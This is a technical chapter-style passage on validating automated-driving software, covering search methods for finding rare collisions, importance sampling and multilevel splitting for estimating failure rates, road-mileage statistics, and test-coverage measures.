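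The diffusion method is less impressive on an intersection where the starting positions also varied. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained one model for each direction from which another vehicle could approach the intersection. For the rarest failures, which occurred in 1.45 of every million runs, 21% of the generated runs ended in a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. For the most common failures, the share of runs ending in a collision rose only from 0.08% to 0.48%. For vehicles from the west, the generated failures matched only 43% of the true ones.

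Measuring this required up to 707 million plain simulations per direction. Nobody could run that many with detailed truck software at 47 seconds a run, so there is no independent way to tell which failures the diffusion model does not find in such a system. The method itself took 100,000 simulations for the lander and another 100,000 for the F-16. At the truck software's speed, each set would take one machine 54 days.

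| Family | What the simulator must offer | Effect of a longer time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | A score for a complete disturbance trajectory | The space to search grows exponentially |
| Tree search through states | A readable state, and restart or exact replay | Partial runs can be reused, but the tree may become too large |
| Adaptive stress testing | Reset, single steps, step probabilities and a miss distance; seeds can replace access to the state | Suits long runs, but learning may take many of them |
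| Diffusion sampling | A score for a complete trajectory, and a disturbance model to sample from | More values to generate per run; tested up to 1,200 |

### A commercial truck planner

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling almost only on simple academic driving models. Warner and colleagues applied both to the planning software of a commercial automated truck. Three of the authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops automated trucks and supported the study. In the test scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's perception of the car's position.

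Measuring the errors of real sensors is expensive, and the results apply only to one set of hardware. The researchers wrote a specification instead. The error at each time step follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1 \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the car lengthwise and sideways. At 8 metres, the typical lengthwise error is 1.16 metres, and at 60 metres it is 2.2. They treat this as an upper bound: a sensor that meets the specification has errors no larger than these, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulations.

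That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. If errors are independent from step to step, the chance that ten in a row exceed one standard deviation in a given direction is about one in 100 million. A real sensor whose errors are smaller but persist, because of glare or spray, could produce a long one-sided error far more often.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
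|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | not reported | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

The commercial planner was much harder to defeat than a standard academic driving model, which crashed in 40.1% of plain runs in the same comparison. Both search methods had 1,000 training runs before this evaluation.

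Adaptive stress testing found collisions with little computation, but nearly all of them followed one pattern. For the collision to happen, the truck has to perceive the car too far to the left, but the trained program first shifted the perceived car to the right, which was unnecessary and made the trajectory less likely. The average log-probability of these failures is 1,379 lower than that of the failures found by the diffusion method, a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ if the logarithms are natural. The comparison is rough because the runs differ in length, but such errors would practically never occur under the researchers' noise model. The diffusion method's failures were about as likely as ordinary runs and more varied than those from adaptive stress testing.

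The researchers then looked for common structure with principal component analysis, which describes many trajectories as combinations of a few basic shapes. The sideways errors were similar in all the failures from adaptive stress testing, and the lengthwise errors fell into three groups. Typical error patterns reconstructed from these groups caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, so an engineer can use one as a regression test. The trained program also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter.

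Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses in 300 runs. Warner and colleagues judged four of the collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 m/s². They attribute the other five to the planner. However, some of the four may have been avoidable. The braking needed to avoid a crash rises without limit as the gap closes, so it can exceed 7 m/s² simply because the truck reacted late. The truck reacted an average of 0.23 seconds before impact, although the time to collision had already dropped below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact. Rerunning the four cases with a truck that brakes as soon as the car crosses the line would show whether they were avoidable.

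These percentages are not accident rates, because the scenario always contains a cut-in and, for the 94.6% and the 3.1%, a trained program chose the errors to cause collisions. The underlying noise model was also specified rather than measured. Turning such results into a failure probability requires weighting each run to correct for how much more often the search produced it than the disturbance model would. Zero collisions in 2,000 plain runs does not show that the planner is safe under this noise, since a planner that failed once in 10,000 cut-ins would still have an 82% chance of completing those runs without a collision.

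### Comparing the tools

An annual contest compares falsification tools on the same set of problems, including an automatic gearbox, a chain of five cars, a pacemaker and a steam condenser with a neural controller. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, with eight tools and uniform random testing as a baseline. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

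Random testing did well. In the version of the contest with a fixed input format, it found violations of 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten attempts, and of another six in at least one attempt. If a team reports a successful search without comparing it to random testing, the problem may just have been easy.

The tools differ most on the harder requirements. One of these requirements is that a car must stay below a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake.

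| Method | Successful attempts out of 10 | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | none |
| ARIsTEO, which searches a fast approximation of the system | 0 | none |
| ATheNA, which adds a score written by an engineer | 0 | none |
| Ψ-TaLiRo with Bayesian optimisation | 5 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee, which searches parts of the formula separately | 8 | 473 |
| CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning | 10 | 31 |
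| Ψ-TaLiRo with Part-X, which divides up the input space | 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro, which uses a language model | 10 | 1 |

GLLMPro gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names of the inputs and the earlier scores, then simulates the inputs that GPT-5 proposes. It found a failure on the first simulation every time, presumably because knowing what a throttle does is enough to suggest holding it down. Such knowledge may help less in finding the errors of a perception network, which often make no sense to people.

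CRLFal was the most consistent tool on the gearbox and the chain of cars. With a limit of only 100 simulations, it succeeded in all ten attempts on 15 of the 16 requirements and in eight of ten on the other. Its reward identifies which part of a run is contributing to a violation, rather than giving a single score at the end. Khandait and colleagues still name no winner, because no tool clearly outperformed all the others. The comparison is also incomplete, since some teams tried only some of the problems and some tools needed separate tuning for each problem. The models are much smaller than a truck's driving software.

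### How a search goes wrong

A search gets no guidance when the score is flat. If the merging car accelerates away, the smallest gap in the run is the one at the start, so later sensor errors don't change the robustness score. This problem shows up as many different trajectories with identical scores. The search may do better with a measure that still varies, such as the smallest time to collision after the truck starts tracking the car.

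A score can also rank runs in the wrong order, as the United Nations rule did for the braking car. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analyses searches that multiply each candidate's probability by $e^{\beta S}$, where a higher score $S$ should mean more danger. It proves that this makes failures more frequent if they tend to score higher than safe runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 fails and $\beta S$ is 5 higher for failures. The share of failures then rises from 0.1% to 13%. If $\beta S$ is instead 5 lower for failures, their share falls to less than 0.001%, and the search does worse than random testing. A tester can check the ranking on a few known failures before starting. Formulas that combine engine speeds in the thousands with road speeds in the tens need particular care, because the larger numbers can outweigh the smaller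 ones.

Local minima are harder to notice. If the car ahead pulls away and then brakes hard, the truck might hit it because the truck has just released its brakes. But letting the car pull away first increases the margin, so a search that accepts only improvements never tries the hard braking that follows. When searches from different starting points end with very different best scores, at least some of them are stuck in local minima. More restarts help, as does a broad search followed by a local search around each promising point.

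Mode collapse means a search keeps finding the same failure. The search's failure rate then looks excellent, as in the 91% for the lunar lander, so the tester has to compare the trajectories. If a few basic shapes describe nearly all of them, the search has probably found one failure mode many times. The tester can add a reward for being different from earlier failures, or fix the fault and search again. More variety usually makes the search less efficient. For vehicles arriving from the north in the intersection study, the cross-entropy method produced collisions 2.7 times as often as the diffusion model but matched only 48% of the true failures, compared with the diffusion model's 90%.

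Some failures occur in the simulator but are of little use. Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which a pilot first flew the opposite way to the instruction, or suddenly climbed into an aircraft that was about to pass safely overhead. They thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model of pilot behaviour predicted, partly because real pilots get an earlier warning that the simulator left out. A log-probability far below that of ordinary runs suggests that a failure may be of little use. If the probability looks normal but the behaviour seems absurd to an expert, the disturbance model probably needs correcting.

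A search that finds no failures is the hardest result to interpret. Lee and colleagues' program found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. None of the tools run on the steam condenser found a violation of its requirement either. Whether a search finds failures can depend on its settings alone. In adaptive stress testing, the learning rate controls how strongly each result changes the program. When Warner and colleagues tuned it, the method caused collisions in 96% of runs at one rate, but in only 3% at rates about three times higher or six times lower.

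Statistical bounds do not always help. Part-X estimates how much of the input space leads to failures, with 95% confidence limits. In the contest, it gave an upper limit of zero for one requirement on the chain of cars, although it had found violations in nine of its ten attempts. A tester can learn more by planting a fault, such as an extra half-second of perception delay for the truck in rare conditions, and checking whether the search finds it. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If the search finds it, the tester should plant a different kind of fault next, because the result shows only that the search works for faults of the first kind.

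## Estimating how often the system fails

A search finds failures but does not measure how often they occur. To estimate that rate, the tester needs to draw runs from the disturbance model $p(x)$, or draw them in some other way and correct for the difference.

### Plain sampling

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws each run at random from the disturbance model and counts the failures. If the truck fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that all of $N$ runs pass is $(1-p)^N$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ would have to be for such a clean series to have only a 5% chance:

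$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For the trucking study's 2,000 clean runs, this gives an upper limit of 0.15%, or one collision in 668 cut-ins. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million clean runs. At 47 seconds each, they would take 4.5 machine-years, or 39 hours on a thousand machines. If one run fails, the tester needs 4.7 million runs in total.

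The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If the truck collided in 0.15% of cut-ins, one in 20 series of 2,000 runs would still have no collisions. A tester who repeats the series with new random seeds until one has no collisions therefore learns nothing from that series. Runs from a covering array or a search don't count towards $N$, because they aren't sampled from $p(x)$.

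Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound, gives a much looser limit:

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of failures. For 2,000 clean runs, the limit is 2.7%, about 18 times as high as before. The inequality holds for any result between 0 and 1, including scores, so it makes no use of the fact that a rare yes-or-no event varies very little. It is a poor choice for counting collisions.

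An upper limit is also easier to get than an estimate. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give the relative variance of plain sampling as $(1-p)/(pN)$. For rare failures, the relative error is therefore about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, equivalently state that estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs.

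| Goal, for a failure probability of one in a million | Runs | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from clean runs | 3 million | 4.5 years |
| Estimate with a 10% error | 100 million | 149 years |
| Upper limit from Hoeffding's inequality | 1.5 trillion | 2.2 million years |

Brute-force sampling can work if the simulator is fast. Wang and colleagues ran simulations of their intersection on a computer cluster for three weeks. The 707 million runs with a vehicle coming from the south contained 1,028 collisions, enough to estimate the collision rate with a relative error of about 3%.

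### The same arithmetic on the road

The research institute RAND applied the 3/N rule to road tests in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, with miles in place of runs. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

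A system with a death rate 20% below the human one would probably still fail this test. It would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9% chance of having none.

RAND calculated that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show that a system has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the system about 44. Chance alone moves a count of 44 by about 6.6, its square root, so a gap of 11 is just large enough to be convincing. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this figure and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo because the calculations rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This criticism matters more for a fleet with zero to ten deaths than for one with 44.

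Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was about 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). At that pace, it would have reached roughly 350 million by the start of December.

The June total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but the zero-failure formula no longer applies to deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* recounts that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. With one death, the 95% limit is 4.74 divided by the mileage, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate in 2024 was 1.20, so this mileage is too low to show that the cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The comparison is also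 rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

For less rare events, the miles are more than enough. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar streets. Its percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of three, 8.8, is far below 58. Waymo shows that once the human comparison group has more than 100 million miles, adding more leaves the interval for the comparison almost unchanged, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller count.

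At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would take more than 20 years to reach 5 billion miles. By then, its cars would be running very different software. Simulation can at least test a single version, if the number of runs is manageable.

### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling makes it manageable by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, the proposal $q(x)$, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$:

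$$P_{fail} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ such runs:

$$\hat{P}_{fail} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \notin \psi\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A failure that the proposal produces 1,000 times too often counts for one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every possible failure, but its variance depends heavily on the choice:

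$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{P}_{fail}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[w^2\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right] - P_{fail}^2\right)$$

The ideal proposal is the disturbance model restricted to failures, $q^*(x) = p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}/P_{fail}$. Every run would then fail and have the same weight, $P_{fail}$, so the variance would be zero and a single run would give the exact answer. But writing down $q^*$ requires knowing $P_{fail}$, which is the number the tester wants to estimate, so practical methods try to approximate $q^*$.

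The simplified cut-in with a 13-metre gap shows how much even a crude proposal can help. A collision there requires both slow perception and a braking car, and has a probability of one in 50,000. Suppose the tester makes each of the two happen in half of the runs. A quarter of the runs then end in a collision, and each collision has a weight of

$$w = \frac{0.00002}{0.25} = 0.00008$$

If 100 runs contain 23 collisions, the estimate is 23 × 0.00008 / 100 = 0.0000184, or one in about 54,000, with a standard error of 18%. Reducing the expected error to 10% takes about 300 runs, or four hours. Plain sampling would need 5 million runs, or more than seven years, for the same error.

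This was easy because the tester already knew which disturbances cause the collision. In a real system, the tester has to learn the proposal distribution from simulations.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses a family of distributions $q(x;\theta)$, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean, and moves the parameters $\theta$ towards the ideal proposal in rounds. Corso and colleagues give the update as

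$$\theta_{new} = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \notin \psi\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i;\theta_{old})}\,\log q(x_i;\theta)$$

For bell curves, the new mean is simply the weighted average of the runs that failed. In the first round there may be no such runs, so the method starts with an easier target:

1. Draw runs from the current proposal, which at first is close to the disturbance model.
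2. Find the margin that the worst 10%, say, of the runs fall below. If it is still above the failure threshold, treat those runs as failures for now.
3. Fit the proposal to them, using the weights.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then draw a final set of runs and compute the weighted estimate.

Suppose the car cuts in 8 metres ahead and holds its speed, so that the truck hits it if perception takes longer than 0.88 seconds. The perception delay is normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds. A collision therefore requires a delay more than four standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000. With many runs per round and the standard deviation held fixed, the proposal distribution moves as follows.

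| Round | Mean delay in the proposal | Runs used for the next fit | Runs that collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 s | slower than 0.69 s | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.72 s | slower than 0.81 s | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.83 s | slower than 0.88 s (real collisions) | 25% |
| Final | 0.90 s | none | 59% |

About 450 final runs give an error of 10%. If each of the three learning rounds uses 1,000 runs, the total is about 3,450, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling. The tester should include the learning runs when calculating the speed-up, because they make up most of the total.

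For learned components, the proposal can also be fitted to failures of earlier, weaker versions of the system, which crash more easily but in related ways. Corso and colleagues describe a method that trains a classifier on these failures to estimate how likely each disturbance is to cause one. If the outcome is also partly random, the best proposal multiplies $p(x)$ by the square root of that probability, so a disturbance that causes a failure 1% of the time is weighted one tenth as heavily as one that always does. The method saves runs as long as the old failures resemble the new ones. But retraining can introduce a failure that no earlier version had, and the classifier would have no examples of it.

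### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids having to choose a family of distributions. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, for example the smallest gap in the run falling below 4 metres, then below 2.5 metres, then below zero:

$$P_{fail} = P(d < 4) \times P(d < 2.5 \mid d < 4) \times P(d < 0 \mid d < 2.5)$$

Here $d$ is the smallest gap in a run, and the vertical bar means "given that". The adaptive version in Corso and colleagues' survey finds the levels as it goes:

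1. Draw $N$ runs from the disturbance model and sort them by margin.
2. Set the next level at the margin that the worst 10%, say, fall below. Discard the other runs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ runs again.
4. Change each copy by several small random steps. The rule for accepting steps keeps the copies distributed as $p(x)$ would have them below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the failure threshold, and multiply the shares together.

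If three levels each keep 10% of the runs and 30% of the final copies collide, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

López and Azarbahram describe a version with fixed levels that copies runs while they are still in progress. When the truck's gap first drops below 4 metres, the program saves the complete state of the simulator. It later restarts from that checkpoint several times with fresh random numbers. The simulator must therefore be able to stop and resume exactly. For $M$ runs per level and a chance $p_k$ of passing from level $k$ to the next, they give the approximate relative variance of the estimate as

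$$\sum_{k} \frac{1 - p_k}{p_k M}$$

A probability of one in a million could be split into six steps with a probability of 10% each. The sum is then 54/M, where M is the number of runs per level, so reaching an error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. At 47 seconds each, these runs take 18 days on one machine instead of 149 years. The real error is usually larger because the formula does not account for the similarity between copies of the same run.

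The levels help only if a low margin early in the run makes a collision more likely later. A cut-in at 20 metres can look harmless until the perception network stops detecting the car, and splitting on the gap alone would not favour runs in which detection is about to fail. Adding the time since the last detection to the score would help.

If a tester sets too few levels, there may be no run that reaches the next one. López and Azarbahram's algorithm then returns an estimate of zero, as it also does if it runs out of computing budget partway. Neither result is evidence that the system is safe. Their example is a wireless network, where runs pass through clear stages of degradation, so it provides little evidence about how easily a tester could find good levels for traffic.

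### Experiments with automated driving

In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tested a complete driving system, including its neural networks for perception and control, on a simulated motorway. Their paper, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used adaptive importance sampling to estimate the probability of an accident under a model of ordinary traffic. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. This gain is small compared with those in the worked examples above, partly because importance sampling helps most when failures are extremely rare.

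That approach treats the whole disturbance trajectory as one object. Corso and colleagues also describe proposals that choose a disturbance at each time step according to the current state. The ideal rule is

$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,P_{fail}(s')}{P_{fail}(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows if disturbance $x$ occurs in state $s$. In the simplified cut-in at 8 metres, the failure probability is 2.1% before the car's driver decides whether to brake, 100% if the driver brakes and 0.1% otherwise. The ideal proposal therefore makes the driver brake in 95% of runs instead of 2%. At moments when nothing the other driver does affects the risk, it leaves the behaviour as it is.

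Most moments in traffic are harmless, so they are nearly useless for training a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues removed the uncritical states from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so that the network learned only from those. The trained network then controlled the vehicles around the one under test. They tried this with a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that it made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

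The two speed-ups are not directly comparable. The time plain sampling takes is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so the same method shows a much larger speed-up over plain sampling on a system that rarely crashes.

More recent work has focused on making the estimates reliable when there are several failure modes or many disturbances. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) introduce subset adaptive importance sampling, which combines the levels of multilevel splitting with several proposals at once. Each proposal adapts to the failures nearest to it. A run's weight is $p(x)$ divided by the average of all the proposal densities, so a run doesn't get a huge weight merely because it was unlikely under the proposal that produced it. The method also reuses runs from earlier rounds but gives older ones less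 influence.

Tests of the new method used mathematical formulas instead of driving software, so the true answer was known. One formula has four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000. An earlier cross-entropy method with four proposals ended up covering only two of the regions. With 200 samples per proposal in each round, its typical error was 453% of the true probability, compared with 4.5% for the new method.

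Another test kept the failure probability at 2.33 in 10,000 while raising the number of random inputs.

| Method | Estimate with 20 inputs | Estimate with 80 inputs | Variation between repeats, 80 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-proposal subset method | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 50% |
| Cross-entropy with several proposals | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5% |

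The new method was accurate but needed at least 105,000 samples, drawn in seven to nine rounds of 15,000. Plain sampling would need about a million for the same precision, roughly eight to ten times as many. At the speed of the commercial truck software, 105,000 runs would take 57 days on one machine.

### Weights in high dimension

With 80 inputs, the single-proposal method's estimate was too low by a factor of about 40 million. Repeated estimates differed by only 50%, so their variation did not show how large the error was.

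One cause of such errors is that a weight is a product of many factors. Suppose the proposal shifts each of 20 sensor errors by half a standard deviation, although none of these errors affects the collision. The shifts still enter the weights, and a few runs end up with most of the total. The effective sample size measures the damage:

$$N_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

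The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same, and one if a single run has all the weight. With the 20 useless shifts, 1,000 runs give an effective sample size of about 7. With 40 shifts, which would come from a lengthwise and a sideways error at each of 20 time steps, it takes 22,000 runs to reach an effective sample size of one.

Helal and Elvira's program checks the effective sample size in every round. If it falls below half the number of samples, the program flattens the weights before updating the proposals, so that a few extreme runs cannot determine the next round. For the final estimate, the tester should compute the effective sample size over the failing runs only, since safe runs contribute nothing to the sum.

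Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. If a collision depends only on the average sideways error over 20 steps, the proposal needs to shift one quantity instead of 20. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, look for such combinations of inputs automatically. They fit a fast approximation to a limited number of simulations, find the combinations that most affect the result, and rotate the inputs to line up with them. They then fit the approximation again and use it to build the proposal. On test functions and industrial problems, this reduced the number of simulations needed for a precise estimate. They warn that a poor first approximation can bias the later steps, and recommend checking it on simulations left out of the fit.

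### Failure modes the proposal never visits

A good effective sample size does not rule out a missing failure mode. In the simplified cut-in with an 8-metre gap, the total collision probability is 2.1%, and most collisions involve normal perception and a braking car. Suppose an earlier search found only the collisions with slow perception. Under the tester's proposal, perception is slow in half of the runs and the car brakes in only one run in 1,000. A cross-entropy update can produce such a proposal by itself, because it concentrates sampling on the failures found so far.

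In 61% of attempts, 1,000 runs from this proposal will include none with normal perception and a braking car. The estimate is then about 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 21, even though its standard error is only 3% of the estimate. If one such run does occur, its weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 4%. The estimator is still correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is far from the true value. Two warning signs of this problem are a sudden jump in the estimate after one run and repeated estimates that differ by much more than their error bars.

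The usual diagnostics do not catch the 61% of cases without a jump. All the colliding runs have nearly the same weight, so their effective sample size is close to its maximum. Over all 1,000 runs it is about 500, which would just about pass Helal and Elvira's threshold. The average weight is about 0.98 when it should be one. The missing 0.02 is the probability of the braking cars, but random variation of about 0.03 in the average would hide it.

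Mixing in plain sampling helps detect failures that the proposal misses, but only fairly common ones. If the tester draws 10% of the runs from the disturbance model and computes the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, and the chance that 1,000 runs miss the braking cars falls from 61% to 9%. If none of the 100 plain runs fails, however, the tester can conclude only that the failures the proposal missed have a total probability below about 3%. A missed failure mode with a probability of one in 100,000 would almost certainly go undetected.

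Known failures provide a more direct test. For each collision found by any search so far, the tester can compute how likely the proposal is to produce a similar one. If that probability is close to zero, the tester should add a component to the proposal around that collision. This is a good reason to search for varied failures before estimating the failure rate.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

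Even a perfect estimate gives the truck's failure rate only under the assumption that disturbances follow $p(x)$. The rarer the failure, the more the estimate depends on the tails of $p(x)$, where there is the least data.

In the example with the bell-shaped perception delay, the collision probability was 3.2 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation is 0.08 seconds instead of 0.07, the probability is seven times as high. A few thousand recorded cut-ins would reveal that difference, but they might not reveal a second cause of delay, such as glare that adds 0.3 seconds in one cut-in out of 1,000. This glare would raise the standard deviation only from 0.0700 to 0.0706 seconds, and a bell curve fitted to the data would look the same as before, but the collision probability would be about 20 times as high.

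Assuming that disturbances are independent can be just as misleading. If slow perception and braking are unrelated, the 13-metre cut-in has a collision probability of one in 50,000. But heavy rain might cause both. If the car brakes in half of the cut-ins in which perception is slow, the probability is one in 2,000, which is 25 times as high, even though the truck and the frequency of slow perception are unchanged.

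More simulation runs cannot reveal such errors, because every run uses the same model, but recorded traffic sometimes can. Among 10,000 recorded cut-ins, slow perception and a braking car should almost never occur together if they are independent, but should occur together about five times if rain makes both more likely.

The tester can also check how much the estimate depends on the disturbance model without new simulations. Changing $p(x)$ changes only the weights, so the same runs can give an estimate for each plausible model, as long as the proposal covers the failures that matter under all of them. If the estimates range from one in 50,000 to one in 2,000, recording more real cut-ins will narrow the range more than running more simulations.

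## Measuring what has been covered

A failure estimate covers only what the disturbance model can produce, and a search that finds no failures covers only the places it reached. Testers therefore also measure coverage, the share of some list or space that their tests have exercised. To interpret a coverage score, a reader has to know what the tester counted, what total they divided by, and whether test sets with higher scores find more faults. The *t*-way coverage of covering arrays counts the combinations of values tested and divides by the number possible, but for most other criteria the total is harder to determine.

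### Filling a space evenly

Some criteria treat each test as a point in a space with one dimension per factor. The dispersion of a set of tests $P$ in a space $X$ is the distance from the most neglected point of the space to its nearest test:

$$\delta(P) = \max_{x \in X}\ \min_{p \in P} \lVert x - p \rVert$$

Suppose the tester runs the truck's cut-in at gaps of 10.5, 21.5, 32.5, 43.5 and 54.5 metres, the middles of five equal bins between 5 and 60 metres. The points farthest from any test are the ends of the range and the midpoints between neighbouring tests. Each is 5.5 metres from the nearest test, so the dispersion is 5.5 metres. A sixth test at 7 metres would not change it, because the other empty stretches would be as long as before.

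Dispersion is most useful when combined with the margins. If the car holds its speed and perception takes 0.6 seconds, the truck needs a gap of 6.4 metres, so the test at 10.5 metres passes with a margin of 4.1 metres. Each metre taken off the gap takes a metre off the margin. The dispersion is 5.5 metres, which is more than the smallest margin of 4.1 metres, so the five passes do not rule out a collision, and one does occur at any gap below 6.4 metres. If the smallest margin were larger than the dispersion, the passes would rule out a collision at every gap in the range.

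*Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) proves that a program that keeps testing new cells of a fine enough grid must eventually find a failure, if robustness changes continuously with the inputs and the failures fill a region of some minimum size. A perception network may not meet the continuity condition in practice, because a tiny change to an image can change the network's output sharply.

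Such guarantees also require many more tests as factors are added. Each of the ten cut-in factors can be scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two cut-ins defined as their largest difference in any one factor. If $N$ tests have dispersion $\delta$, boxes with sides of $2\delta$ centred on the tests cover the whole space, so $N(2\delta)^{10} \ge 1$. With 2,000 tests, $\delta$ is at least 0.23 wherever the tester places them. At least one cut-in therefore differs from every test by at least 23% of the range in some factor, which for the gap would be 13 metres. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.05 takes at least 10 billion tests.

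Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It compares the share of tests inside a box with the share of the space that the box occupies, and takes the largest mismatch over all boxes $J$ that start at the lowest corner of the space:

$$D^*(P) = \sup_{J} \left| \frac{\text{tests in } J}{N} - \text{volume of } J \right|$$

For the five evenly spaced gaps, the stretch from 5 metres to just under 21.5 metres makes up 30% of the range but contains one of the five tests, or 20%. No other stretch starting at 5 metres has a larger mismatch, so the star discrepancy is 0.1. If a search instead puts its five tests at 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 metres, the stretch from 5 to 11 metres contains all the tests but makes up only 11% of the range. The star discrepancy is then 0.89 and the dispersion is 49 metres.

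The second, clustered set scores far worse on both measures. But if the car brakes at 2 m/s², the truck needs a gap of 11.3 metres to avoid a collision, so all five clustered tests end in one, compared with only one of the evenly spaced tests. Even spacing is more useful when the tester doesn't know where failures occur. For example, it would be better at exposing a perception network that stops detecting cars at around 45 metres.

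These measures can apply to disturbances, which the tester chooses, or to states, such as the gap and closing speed at each moment. States are more relevant, but usually nobody knows which ones the system can reach, so the total to be covered is unknown. Adimoolam and colleagues point out that a program guided by state coverage can waste much of its time on unreachable regions. A better system can also have lower state coverage. For example, a truck that always brakes early never gets within two metres of the car, so its tests don't cover those states.

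For this reason, Adimoolam and colleagues measure coverage of the inputs. They divide the input space into $l$ equal cells, count the $N_c$ cells that contain at least one test, and define cell occupancy as

$$H = \frac{\log N_c}{\log l}$$

The logarithms keep the score from being vanishingly small, but they also make coverage look higher than it is. The ten-factor cut-in scenario has 9,765,625 cells. If 2,000 runs each fall in a different cell, they cover 0.02% of the cells but score 47%.

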